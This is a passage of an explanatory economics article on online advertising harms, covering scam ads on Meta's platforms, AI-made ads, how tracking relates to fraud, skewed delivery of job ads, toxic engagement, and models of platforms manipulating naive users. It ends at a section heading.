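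Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but declined to give it. Even 3% would be nearly $5 billion. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, or that people had given up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

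According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its software puts the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Suppose a fraudster who stays does harm *H*, and wrongly banning an honest advertiser does harm *B*. If the probability of fraud is *p*, a ban does more good than harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). A 95% threshold is therefore right only if *B* is 19 times *H*. If fraud did five times as much harm as a mistaken ban, the threshold should be about 17%.

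This calculation leaves out a third option besides banning an advertiser or doing nothing. Meta charges suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an auction, which it calls a penalty bid. This works like Pigou's tax on polluters, except that the platform keeps the money. Suppose a scammer takes $200 from each victim and one viewer in a thousand falls for the ad, so each showing is worth 20 cents to the scammer. The best honest ad is worth 10 cents. The platform could penalise the scammer by counting only part of its bid.

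| Part of scammer's bid that counts | Scammer's score | Winner | Platform receives | Viewers' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 cents | Scam | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| 60% | 12 cents | Scam | 16.7 cents | 20 cents |
| 40% | 8 cents | Honest ad | 8 cents | 0 |

The smaller penalty earns the platform two-thirds more without protecting anyone, while the larger one prevents the harm but costs the platform money. Stone said that when Meta tested penalty bids, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. This suggests that the penalties kept some scams out, rather than only making them more profitable for Meta.

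Personalisation can cancel the penalty's effect for the people most at risk. According to the documents, someone who clicks on a scam ad will probably see more scam ads, because the system tries to match ads to people's interests. Suppose a retired teacher clicks on an ad for a fake investment, and the model raises its estimate of her chance of paying from one in a thousand to one in two hundred. Showing her the scam is now worth $1, and it outranks the honest ad even if only 40% of the bid counts. Other people may see fewer scams, but those that remain reach the people most likely to lose money.

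Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement greatly reduces ads for scams and other banned content. In 2024 Meta calculated that such ads made up 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers, who use its platforms to reach customers abroad. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the timing fits the view that Meta could have had far fewer scam ads had it been willing to give up the revenue. According to a document from February 2025, the staff who vet suspicious advertisers were not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, though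 Stone said this was not a hard limit.

### How much of the fraud starts with an ad?

Many scams on social media involve no advertising. Meta estimated that its users faced 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles, in addition to the 15 billion scam ads. In one organic scam reported by Reuters, a former Canadian army officer lost C$40,000 after criminals took over a friend's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment.

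In the United States, people reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). The true losses are probably much higher, since most victims don't report them to the government. Over 40% of the people who lost money had ordered something from an ad and received nothing, a fake or the wrong item, according to Techwalla's *FTC Social Media Scams 2025*. The share of the money lost through ads is unclear, because investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the losses, and some of those start with an ad while others start with a message.

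### What AI adds to scam ads

The FTC points out that scammers can use the same tools as real businesses to buy ads and target people by age, interests or shopping habits. AI also makes the ads cheaper to produce and more convincing. *Grandma got her gun* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online deception, describes ads for fake permits to carry a concealed gun. The ads used AI-generated material, often targeted older people and veterans, and reached millions of people on Meta's platforms.

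Meta's own AI tools may also help scammers. When a Reuters reporter placed test ads that promised an impossible return of 10% a week, Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scams. The state alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes help scammers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. In a class action, three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams similarly allege that Meta helped to create, place and target the ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

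AI-generated ads can also mislead buyers when nobody intends fraud. The Straits Times' *Fake AI ads are ruining the online shopping experience* (2026) describes sellers on Shopee and TikTok Shop who found AI-generated videos misrepresenting their products. One video promoted a novel about abuse as a wholesome adventure for children.

This evidence doesn't establish how much fraud AI has added. Reported losses had begun to climb before generative tools were widely available, and platforms also use AI to catch scammers. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many scam ads would have run without AI and how many people would have believed them.

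On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from millions of scam ads, which people in the EU had seen billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission says Meta did not properly assess the risk from AI-generated impersonations of public figures and failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover, or almost $10 billion based on 2024 revenue, whereas Meta's documents anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

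American cases depend partly on Section 230, a law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish. The Consumer Federation of America, which is also suing Meta, argues that the law does not give the company sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta's defence under Section 230 may be weaker if courts decide that its tools helped to create the ads. Meta also argues that its terms of service never promised to keep every misleading ad from users, which it says would be impossible (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

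### Did less tracking mean less fraud?

Criminals can use the data that companies collect to target ads, even if they never buy an ad themselves. Epsilon, a large data broker, sold lists of financially vulnerable people to fraudsters who promoted fake sweepstakes and psychics. It agreed to pay $150 million to settle criminal charges.

Apple's 2021 limits on tracking by iPhone apps let researchers test the link between tracking and fraud. About 83% of iPhone users refused to let apps track them, while nothing changed on Android phones. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared American zip codes with different shares of iPhones, estimated from phone location data. It measured fraud mainly by complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, from January 2019 to June 2022.

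After Apple's change, complaints fell by 6.1% for each additional 10 percentage points in an area's share of iPhones, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Before the change, complaints had followed similar trends in areas with many and few iPhones. The fall was concentrated in complaints that involve misused personal data, such as identity theft, while complaints about mortgages or student loans changed little. Prices for financial data and data taken from phones rose on dark web markets, as we would expect if criminals had less to sell.

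Bian and colleagues also studied a change in the opposite direction, Congress's 2017 repeal of privacy rules for internet providers before the rules took effect. Complaints then rose in areas where the main providers collected more kinds of data.

The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic may have affected them differently. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the estimated effect shrank by up to half. In the FTC's much broader database, complaints fell by only 1.1% for the same difference in iPhone share. The main estimate has also changed. In a June 2023 draft, Bian and colleagues found that complaints fell by about 3% if another 10% of people refused tracking, but in the 2025 revision the fall was as large as 7.3%.

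They estimate that Apple's change saved consumers about $274 million a year, out of $6 billion in reported losses. They scaled the effect down because some iPhone users accepted tracking, but the 1.1% figure already accounts for this. Without that adjustment, the saving would be about $330 million. Either amount is around 5% of reported losses, which would be a sizeable benefit from a single privacy setting. But the study mainly concerns leaked and stolen data, so it doesn't show whether less tracking makes scam ads less effective.

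### How a neutral job ad reaches mostly men

A job ad can reach mostly men even when the employer asks the platform to show it to every adult in a city. Suppose an engineering firm bids $2 per click, and men and women each click 1% of the time. Its bid is then worth 2 cents per showing for either sex. Clothing and cosmetics companies compete harder to reach women, so the firm wins only 40% of the auctions for women's ad slots but 60% of those for men's. If men and women have equal numbers of slots, 60% of the ad's audience is male, even though no advertiser asked for this.

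In a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, targeting men and women alike. Over 20% more men than women saw it, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. The main reason was that showing ads to young women cost more. An employer could try to correct this by bidding more to reach women, but rules against targeting job ads by gender can also prevent that.

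The platform's predictions can further skew who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, also from 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for different jobs and requested the same audience for each. In the most extreme cases, the ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men, and the ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% women. Facebook's software had predicted who would respond to each ad based on its content.

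Even when such predictions are accurate on average, they may turn a moderate difference in interest into a near-total difference in who hears about a job. If women were half as likely as men to click on the lumber ad, showing it to a woman might be worth 1 cent and showing it to a man 2 cents. If most rival ads were worth about 1.5 cents, the lumber ad would win nearly every auction for men and almost none for women.

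Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites Ali and colleagues' work as an example of how platforms can limit people's opportunities. He traces such problems to models that companies build for accuracy and efficiency, with little regard for fairness. The ad auction has a related flaw because the employer's bid reflects what the firm would gain from a new employee but not what she would gain from the job. If one click in a thousand leads to a hire that makes the new employee $5,000 better off, each click is worth an extra $5. If one showing in a hundred gets a click, a showing valued at 2 cents in the auction is really worth 7. Some of her gain may come at the expense of another applicant who would have got the job. But if the same groups keep missing the ads, they lose out repeatedly and can't complain about ads they never saw.

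The law and Facebook's systems have both changed since these studies. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop American advertisers from targeting ads for jobs, housing or credit by age, gender or postcode. This did not limit how Facebook's own software delivered the ads. A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice addressed delivery and led Meta to build a "variance reduction system". The system compares the sex and estimated race of people who have seen a housing ad with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads. The settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026.

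Such corrections have limits. Employers can still influence who sees an ad by choosing which people to picture in it, a practice that *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* examines. Baumann also finds that rules meant to make automated decisions fairer can leave some groups significantly worse off. We can't infer from the 2019 figures how skewed ad delivery is today, because Meta has since replaced much of the software.

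Newer AI could reduce the skew by using more information about individuals. If a model has data showing that a woman has worked as a welder for ten years, it can rely less on her gender in its predictions. But she may still be more expensive to reach than a man, and newer models can also rely on stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella's language model, for example, tended to treat people asking technical questions as men.

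### When harmful content pays

An ad-funded platform can earn more by keeping people on it for longer, even if they don't enjoy what they see. Suppose a platform earns a cent for each minute people spend in its feed. If a cousin's holiday photos hold a user's attention for 10 seconds and an angry argument about immigration holds it for 30, the argument earns three times as much. Even if the argument leaves the user upset for the rest of the evening, the platform loses nothing unless they use the app less.

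Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, tested part of this account with a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and people moved some of their browsing to other sites. Having less to read may not by itself explain the drop, because people spent slightly more time on Facebook when a similar extension hid ads.

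People may pay attention to toxic posts because they value them, as many people value crime novels. A companion survey experiment therefore measured whether people clicked to reveal toxic posts and how much they wanted to be paid for a task that involved reading them. The results on wellbeing were mixed, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev concludes that toxic content can increase platform use while making users worse off.

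If the 10% figure held for everyone, a platform that removed toxic posts would have about 10% less time to show ads. Facebook could make up for this by raising its ad load from 12.8% to about 14.3%, since users respond so little to extra ads. But it would earn more by raising the ad load and keeping the toxic posts.

Platforms also have incentives to remove toxic posts, because many advertisers don't want their brands to appear beside abuse and the posts may drive away people who never took part in the experiment. A subscription service also wants to hold people's attention so that they renew, although it gains less from each extra minute. Switching from ads to subscriptions would therefore weaken the incentive to promote toxic posts but not remove it.

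The feed causes this harm, and advertising contributes by making the feed profitable. The same is true of the infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations that the Commission criticised in July 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*. Comparing users with and without ads can't measure such harms, because the 0.5% of Facebook users who see no ads in their feeds still use a service designed to earn money from everyone else's attention.

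### Ads that pay for other people's harm

Advertising also funds websites that publish false news. Automated systems target readers and show them ads on whatever sites they visit, so companies no longer choose each publication they fund, as they did when they bought magazine space. A car maker can end up funding a false story about vaccines. In *Companies Inadvertently Fund Online Misinformation Despite Consumer Backlash* (2024), Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues found that companies using automated ad platforms were about ten times as likely to have their ads appear on misinformation sites as companies that did not use them. Most of the managers they surveyed didn't know that their company's ads appeared there.

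AI could add to this problem by making such sites cheaper to run. A site with a million page views a month might earn $2,000 from ads. It would lose money if its articles cost $3,000 to write, but it would make a profit if a language model produced them for $200. The stories harm readers who believe them and people those readers affect, such as a baby who catches measles from an unvaccinated child.

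Some ads harm third parties even when the product works as promised. In the first eight months of 2026, Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for "nudifiers", AI apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). Many came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. A man who uses such an app on a classmate's photo may be satisfied with it, so his feedback gives the platform no reason to lower the ad's quality score. Better targeting increases the harm by finding more buyers like him.

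Political ads could also affect people who never see them, by changing how parties behave. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2025), in *AI and Social Media*, model two ways in which platforms can polarise voters. In the first, AI recommendations designed to hold attention show people fewer opposing views. In the second, platforms earn money from targeted political ads, which push voters further apart. In both cases, the parties respond by moving apart too. Competition between parties can also encourage a platform to choose ads over subscriptions. When one party dominates, subscriptions earn the platform more and these polarising effects disappear.

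The best evidence offers little support for the second mechanism. Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, and found no detectable effect on polarisation. Most ads from the presidential campaigns had gone to people who already supported the candidate. But the parties campaigned as usual, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would choose more moderate positions if nobody saw targeted ads.

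## When does knowing users better help them, and when does it exploit their mistakes?

Most ads promote legal products that suit some buyers and disappoint others. A platform that knows its users well could steer each one towards products they will like, or products whose faults they will be slow to notice. Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, with different co-authors, have built two models of when a platform would exploit its users. One is about products that look better than they are, and the other is about ads that seem more informative than they are.

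### Products that hide their faults

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call a product glossy if something about it hides its faults for a time. Their examples include mobile games such as Candy Crush and FarmVille, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early. The companies then make money by selling extras in the game.

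In the model, every product is either good or worthless, and nobody knows which at the start. Only worthless products give users bad experiences, which can come at any time once the product's gloss has faded. After one bad experience, the user knows that the product is worthless and stops buying it.

Users know that some worthless products are glossy and how long gloss tends to last. Their confidence in a product therefore rises with each month without trouble, but no higher than it should. The platform always charges exactly what users expect the product to be worth, so the price rises with their confidence.

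Suppose half of all products are good and worth $20 a month, and the other half are worthless. Half of the worthless ones start out glossy, and once the gloss has gone, users take three months on average to notice the faults. The table shows how likely a user thinks her product is to be good, and what she pays.

| Months without a bad experience | Gloss lasts one month on average | Gloss lasts two years on average |
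|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, $10.00 | 50%, $10.00 |
| 3 | 69%, $13.80 | 60%, $12.00 |
| 12 | 98%, $19.60 | 74%, $14.80 |

A year without trouble is strong evidence that a product is good if gloss fades quickly, but users rightly remain doubtful if it lasts for years.

A user with a worthless product keeps paying until she notices that it is worthless. Suppose the price stays at $10 a month. If the product is made to look good for one month and she then takes an average of three months to notice, it costs her $40 on average. If it is made to look good for two years, it costs her $270. She loses more if the price rises with her confidence. Most of this money is a transfer to the platform, and the loss to society is that she could have been using something better.

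### What changes when the platform can see the gloss

Before AI, the platform in this model knows no more than the user. It offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good until she has a bad experience, then the next most likely, and so on. The price equals the value she expects, and her expectations are correct, so she breaks even on average.

With AI, the platform can tell which products are glossy for a particular user, because it has data on the purchases, browsing and reviews of similar people. Users don't realise this, so they judge each product as they did before and infer nothing from the platform's choice to offer it.

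The platform earns most when a user stays with one product, because her confidence in the product and its price keep rising. If she has a bad experience, the platform has to start again with another product that she trusts less. So it looks for products that will go a long time without disappointing her.

In this example, half of all products are good and a quarter are worthless without gloss, so a product without gloss has a two-in-three chance of being good. After a year, 67% of the people using such a product will have had no bad experience. For a glossy product whose gloss lasts a month, the figure is 3%, so the platform avoids glossy products and users benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect. But if the gloss never fades, nobody has a bad experience with the glossy product, and the platform prefers it even though it is worthless. This is the manipulation effect.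 Manipulation can be profitable even if the gloss eventually fades, but how long the gloss has to last depends on how fast users notice faults and how much the platform cares about early revenue.

The number of products also matters. Suppose the platform has two products and the user thinks both equally promising. There is a 44% chance that at least one is glossy. If gloss lasts, the platform offers a glossy product whenever it has one, and that product is worth nothing. When neither is glossy, it offers a product worth $13.33 a month on average. On average, then, the user pays $10 for something worth $7.50, and loses $2.50. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of products.

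| Products to choose from | User's average gain per month if gloss fades quickly | User's average gain per month if gloss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +$2.50 | −$2.50 |
| 5 | +$3.32 | −$6.84 |
| 10 | +$3.33 | −$9.25 |

These are gains at the starting price of $10. When gloss lasts, a wider choice harms users because the platform is more likely to find something glossy to offer them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a "double whammy", since the same advances in AI help platforms learn about users and offer them more products. The result requires users to start with similar opinions of all the products. If they strongly preferred a few brands, a platform would find it harder to interest them in an unknown glossy one.

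The platform's profits rise whether it helps users or manipulates them. To tell which is happening, we would need to know how long a product's faults stay hidden. A buyer finds out within a day that new shoes pinch, but may take years to discover that a supplement does nothing. If the model is right, AI recommendations should be more trustworthy for shoes than for supplements.

### Does the platform need to know everything?

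The platform in the model identifies without error which products start out glossy. No real system could do that, but a less accurate one would have similar, smaller effects. If it classified products correctly 80% of the time, users with two products to choose from would gain $1.50 a month instead of $2.50 when gloss fades quickly, and lose $1.50 instead of $2.50 when it lasts. More accurate AI would therefore increase the benefit in some markets and the harm in others.

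Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that only worthless products are glossy, but say that their results hold as long as worthless products are more likely to be glossy than good ones. A more serious limitation is that users in the model learn only from their own experience. Real users can also read reviews by people who have used the product for longer, which in effect makes the gloss fade sooner. Fake reviews would make it last longer.

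### One ad, two readers

The second model, in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, concerns users' mistakes about ads. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that an ad gives each person a good or bad impression of a product. People the product would suit are more likely to form a good impression, so the impression is informative. But some people form a good impression of a product that doesn't suit them, and naive users underestimate how often this happens.

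Suppose an ad for coffee pods reaches 100 people, and the pods would suit 30 of them. The ad gives a good impression to 24 of those 30 (80%) and to 28 of the other 70 (40%). A sophisticated user who gets a good impression works out that the pods suit 24 of the 52 people who got one, so she puts her chance at 46%. A naive user who gets a good impression thinks that only 7 of the 70 (10%) would get one, so he puts his chance at 24 out of 31, or 77%.

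Users who get a bad impression become less optimistic. Averaged over good and bad impressions, sophisticated users think there is a 30% chance that the pods suit them, the same as before the ad. Some buy more pods and others buy fewer, and in the model these changes cancel out. So the seller gains nothing by advertising to sophisticated users, even though the ad helps them choose. Naive users' average belief rises from 30% to 44%, and they buy more. All the money the platform can earn from advertising therefore comes from naive users.

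Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this result is so stark partly because of the kind of demand they assume. With other kinds, informing sophisticated users could raise or lower sales, but ads would still increase naive users' purchases by more than sophisticated users'.

James Siderius, one of the model's authors, explains in Tuck School of Business' *The Winners and Losers in a World of Digital Advertising* that sophisticated users understand that someone has aimed the ad at them, and so react to it more cautiously. They are not better at telling good products from bad. Naivety in this sense has little to do with intelligence, so an engineer who doesn't know how ad targeting works could be naive.

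### Why naive users see more ads

To put a value on the ad, suppose the first pod each month is worth $1 to someone the pods suit and 40 cents to anyone else. Each additional pod is worth a cent less than the one before, and the pods cost nothing to make. Without ads, the seller earns most by charging 29 cents, and each person buys 29 pods a month.

| | What the user thinks the ad is worth per month | What it is really worth |
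|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated user | 51 cents | 51 cents |
| Naive user | $1.82 | −42 cents |

The naive user would put up with a lot of interruption for information that he thinks is worth $1.82, although acting on it costs him 42 cents. The platform exploits this by raising the ad load until he is almost ready to leave. Sophisticated users would leave well before then.

A well-meaning planner who could tell naive users from other users would show ads to both groups, since ads carry useful information, but would show fewer to naive users. But naive users, given the choice, would pick the plan with more ads.

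### How naive users raise prices for everyone

Now suppose half of users are naive and see the ad, while the other half are sophisticated and use a service without ads. The seller can't tell them apart and charges everyone the same price. Because the ad makes naive users want more pods, the seller's best price rises from 29 to 31 cents.

Sophisticated users lose 60 cents a month from the higher price, even though they have never seen the ad. This is an externality in the strict sense, because naive users don't consider how their purchases affect other people's prices. Naive users lose the same 60 cents, plus 42 cents from misreading the ad, so they are $1.02 a month worse off.

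The seller's profit rises by $1.30 per user, which the platform can collect in ad fees. Users lose 81 cents on average, so total surplus in this example rises before we count the time that the ads take. It rises because a monopolist sells too few pods to begin with, and misled customers buy more. A competitive market, where the price is close to the cost of production, would have no such shortfall to correct, and nobody compensates the users in either case.

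AI could reduce this spillover if it helped sellers identify who is naive. If the seller could charge each group a separate price, sophisticated users would again pay 29 cents, while naive users would pay 33 cents. Acemoglu and colleagues find that naive users are always worse off when sellers can do this. Sophisticated users gain if sellers can identify nearly everyone. They may not gain if sellers can identify only some people, because advertising to naive users becomes more profitable and the price for everyone else can rise.

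### Separate plans

If a platform can offer only one plan, its sophisticated users partly protect naive users. Filling the service with ads would drive sophisticated users away, and the more of them there are, the more subscription revenue the platform would lose. It chooses ads only if naive users misjudge the ads badly enough to make up for that lost revenue.

That protection weakens once the platform can offer two plans. It sells sophisticated users a subscription without ads and gives naive users a free service with a heavy ad load. Because it no longer has to choose between the groups, it turns to ads where it would previously have relied on subscriptions. Sophisticated users still provide a little protection, because the seller has to keep its price low enough for them. In the pod example, the price is 31 cents if half of users are naive and 33 cents if nine in ten are.

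Many services offer both kinds of plan. Among streaming services that did so in 2025, 46% of subscriptions included ads, according to a figure cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. Some of these subscribers may have chosen ads because they are short of money, so the figure doesn't show how many are naive. In an extension of the model, users differ both in how well they understand ads and in how much they would pay to avoid them. The platform may then offer up to four plans, and among people equally willing to pay, naive users still see at least as many ads as sophisticated ones. But if users differ only in willingness to pay, the platform can still offer a cheap plan with ads and an expensive ad-free plan without misleading anyone.

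### Why competition may not help

If two sellers offer identical pods and there are no ads, each undercuts the other until the price falls to the cost of making them. Ads can prevent this by making identical products seem different. A naive user who has a good impression of brand A and has seen nothing about brand B expects his first pod from A to be worth 86 cents and his first from B 58 cents. Brand A can charge him up to 28 cents more than B, nearly as much as a monopolist would charge without ads. A sophisticated user with the same impression would pay only 10 cents more for A. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in some cases prices are higher with two advertisers than with a single seller that doesn't advertise.

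Competition between platforms helps somewhat more. Two rival platforms undercut each other's subscription fees until the fees reach zero, and then rely entirely on ads if the ads influence users enough. The heavier of the two ad loads is lighter than a monopoly's, but still heavier than the best level for sophisticated users. Cutting the ad load further would not win over naive users, because they think the ads are useful.

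Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that when a platform relies on ads aimed at naive users, both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. But the monopoly platform in their model takes the full value of its entertainment from users, through fees or ads, so they gain nothing from the service to offset what they lose on the product. Real users seem to gain quite a lot, judging by the $31 a month that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for Facebook, even if part of that reflects a fear of being left out. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect higher prices and too many ads, but only a weak reason to think that people would be better off without free platforms.

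### Could platforms make people more naive?

In the basic model, naive users' misjudgement is fixed. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a platform that can influence it, for example through how it designs, places or targets ads. The platform always makes ads as misleading to naive users as it can, because each good impression leads to more purchases at a higher price, and because naive users who find ads more useful put up with more of them.

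In the pod example, suppose the platform could convince naive users that nobody ever gets a good impression of a product that doesn't suit them. Anyone who liked the ad would then be certain the pods suited them. Naive users' average belief would rise from 44% to 56%, and the price would rise to 33 cents. Competition between platforms would reduce the number of ads but not how misleading each one was. The model leaves out anything that might make a platform hold back, such as fear of lawsuits, and we can't use it to estimate how much more persuasive AI makes real ads.

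### Do users stay naive?

Someone who has bought three disappointing gadgets from Instagram ads may trust a fourth ad less. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by assuming that a naive user becomes sophisticated as soon as an ad gives him a good impression of a product that turns out not to suit him. Meanwhile, some users leave, and newcomers, many of them naive, replace them.

Suppose 40% of newcomers are sophisticated, and a naive user sees an ad for a new product every two months on average. As with the pods, 28% of these ads give him a good impression of something that doesn't suit him, so each month he has about a 14% chance of learning from the mistake and becoming sophisticated. If 10% of users leave and are replaced each month, the sophisticated share settles at 75%. Doubling the number of ads raises it to 84%, because naive users learn faster. A platform that shows too many ads today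 will therefore have fewer naive users later, which gives it some reason to limit its advertising.

If half of users leave each month, only 53% are sophisticated, and learning makes much less difference. Acemoglu and colleagues think this case is more realistic, because only around 5–8% of people who install a typical app are still using it after 30 days. But people who delete an app don't forget what they have learned about ads when they move to the next one. The relevant turnover is the arrival of people who are new to online advertising, which is much slower, and Facebook in particular keeps many of its users for years. So the model probably overstates how many people stay naive.

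Its assumption about learning errs in the other direction, since few people would become fully sophisticated after one bad purchase. People may blame the seller rather than the way platforms target ads. They may also not realise that the purchase was bad. Here the effects in the two models reinforce each other, because a glossy product delays the disappointment from which a naive user would learn. New kinds of AI-made ads could also make experienced users naive again for a time. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation can last once people are used to platforms that know so much about them.

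### The ad as a recommendation

Both models rely on users who don't fully understand what the platform is doing. In the model of glossy products, users draw no conclusions from what the platform offers them. If they did, they might treat an offer of anything but the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform could then be unable to use its knowledge at all. That would protect users from glossy products, but it would also stop the platform from steering them towards better products.

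People might also take an ad as a sign that they would like the product, because the company wouldn't have paid to reach them unless its algorithm had predicted that they would. *Targeted Advertising as Implicit Recommendation* (Ning, Shin and Yu, 2025) studies perfectly rational consumers who reason this way but also know that the advertiser wants their money.

Suppose an app costs $50. It is worth $100 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest, and people can't tell which group they are in. The advertiser has an algorithm that predicts the right group for 90% of people. If it showed the ad only to people the algorithm picked, the app would suit 69% of them, and anyone who saw the ad would be wise to buy. But the advertiser would then be tempted to show the ad to everyone. If it did, the app would suit only 20% of viewers, and it would no longer make sense for them to pay $50.

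The outcome lies in between. The advertiser adds unsuitable people to its audience until the app suits exactly half of those who see the ad. At that point, viewers are just willing to pay $50, and they buy only often enough to cover the advertiser's costs.

| Accuracy of the algorithm | Share of people predicted not to like the app who still see the ad | Share of viewers the app suits |
|---|---|---|
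| 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 14% | 50% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% |

Here the advertiser shows the ad to everyone the algorithm picks. As predictions improve, an ad becomes a stronger recommendation, and the advertiser uses the extra trust to reach more people who won't like the app. Even with a perfect algorithm, the advertiser knowingly sends half of the ads to the wrong people, so badly matched ads are not always a sign of poor technology.

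These consumers don't lose on average, because they allow for the advertiser's motives, but they don't gain either. They can gain if the price is fixed and they can judge the app for themselves, say by reading about it. In that case they have no reason to withhold their data, because the advertiser might not find them without it.

Consumers do less well when the advertiser sets the price, because it mostly uses their trust to charge more instead of showing the ad to more people. In Ning and colleagues' 2022 version, consumers' gains fall to zero in most cases as the algorithm approaches perfect accuracy. Some consumers then do better by hiding their data, since an advertiser that can't tell who will like the app may charge a lower price that suits everyone.

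In two other models, people draw rational inferences from what they are shown. In Shin and Yu (2021), *Targeted Advertising and Consumer Inference*, people who see a targeted ad infer both the advertiser's quality and whether they would like that kind of product. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), consumers draw conclusions from how prominently a platform displays a product. The platform may give the best position to a product that is worse for both sides than an alternative, because this gives it more influence over what people look at next. Revealing how the platform decides on prominence helps consumers who begin with moderate expectations, but revealing how it chooses its recommendations does not.

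Some evidence suggests that people treat targeting as a recommendation. Ning and colleagues describe laboratory studies by Summers and others in which everyone saw the same ad. People who were told it was based on their browsing history were more interested in buying than people who were told it wasn't. This counts against the assumption that users learn nothing from a platform's choices. But it doesn't show that they are sophisticated, because a naive user would react the same way. To distinguish naive users from sophisticated ones, researchers could check whether people become more sceptical when they learn that the advertiser also profits from showing the ad to people who won't like the product.

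### The case for better matching

Many experts are more optimistic and expect more data to bring more informative ads and better-suited products. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the economist Hal Varian and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun among them. The model of glossy products supports this view when buyers discover faults quickly, as they probably do with a large share of everyday purchases. A platform that wants customers to come back then has good reason to find them things they like.

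The optimists' best evidence is an experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced Facebook users' targeted ads with untargeted ones, and the users eventually spent less time on the site. The researchers also simulated a version of Facebook that charged a subscription instead of showing ads. It earned about as much as the version with ads but left users worse off, mainly because people dislike ads much less than they dislike paying. If Facebook offered both versions, about 17% of users would choose to pay. The researchers conclude that the success of ad-funded platforms doesn't seem to reflect exploitation.

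This contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues' view that subscriptions would be better for users, but the two studies measure different things. The simulation covers what people gain from using Facebook, assuming the quality of posts stays the same. It leaves out what happens after someone clicks on an ad and buys something. In the pod example, naive users would also click more on well-targeted ads and be happy to see them, while losing $1.02 a month on coffee. The experiment therefore can't show whether people are right to prefer targeted ads.

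Even pure persuasion could in principle benefit consumers, depending on who designs it. Dai and Koh model a monopolist whose product costs nothing to make and is worth between $0 and $100 to each consumer, with every value equally likely.

| Advertising | Price |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| Equally persuasive to everyone, designed for profit | $57 |
| Targeted, designed for profit | About $82 |
| Targeted, designed to benefit consumers | About $27 |

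The most profitable campaign targets people who would pay a little less than $82 and persuades them to pay $82, so the seller can raise its price without losing them. The campaign that is best for consumers persuades people who value the product at less than $27 to pay $27. This adds so many potential customers that the seller cuts its price to $27 to reach them. Everyone who would have paid $50 saves $23, but the people persuaded by the ads pay more than the product is worth to them.

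A platform that earns its money from sellers has little reason to run the second kind of campaign. Dai and Koh also let the designer decide how much consumers learn about whether the product suits them. The most profitable plan is then to tell them nothing and rely on persuasion. The best plan for consumers, judged by what the product was worth to them before the ads, gives them some information and doesn't try to persuade them.

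## How much more persuasive does AI personalisation make an ad?

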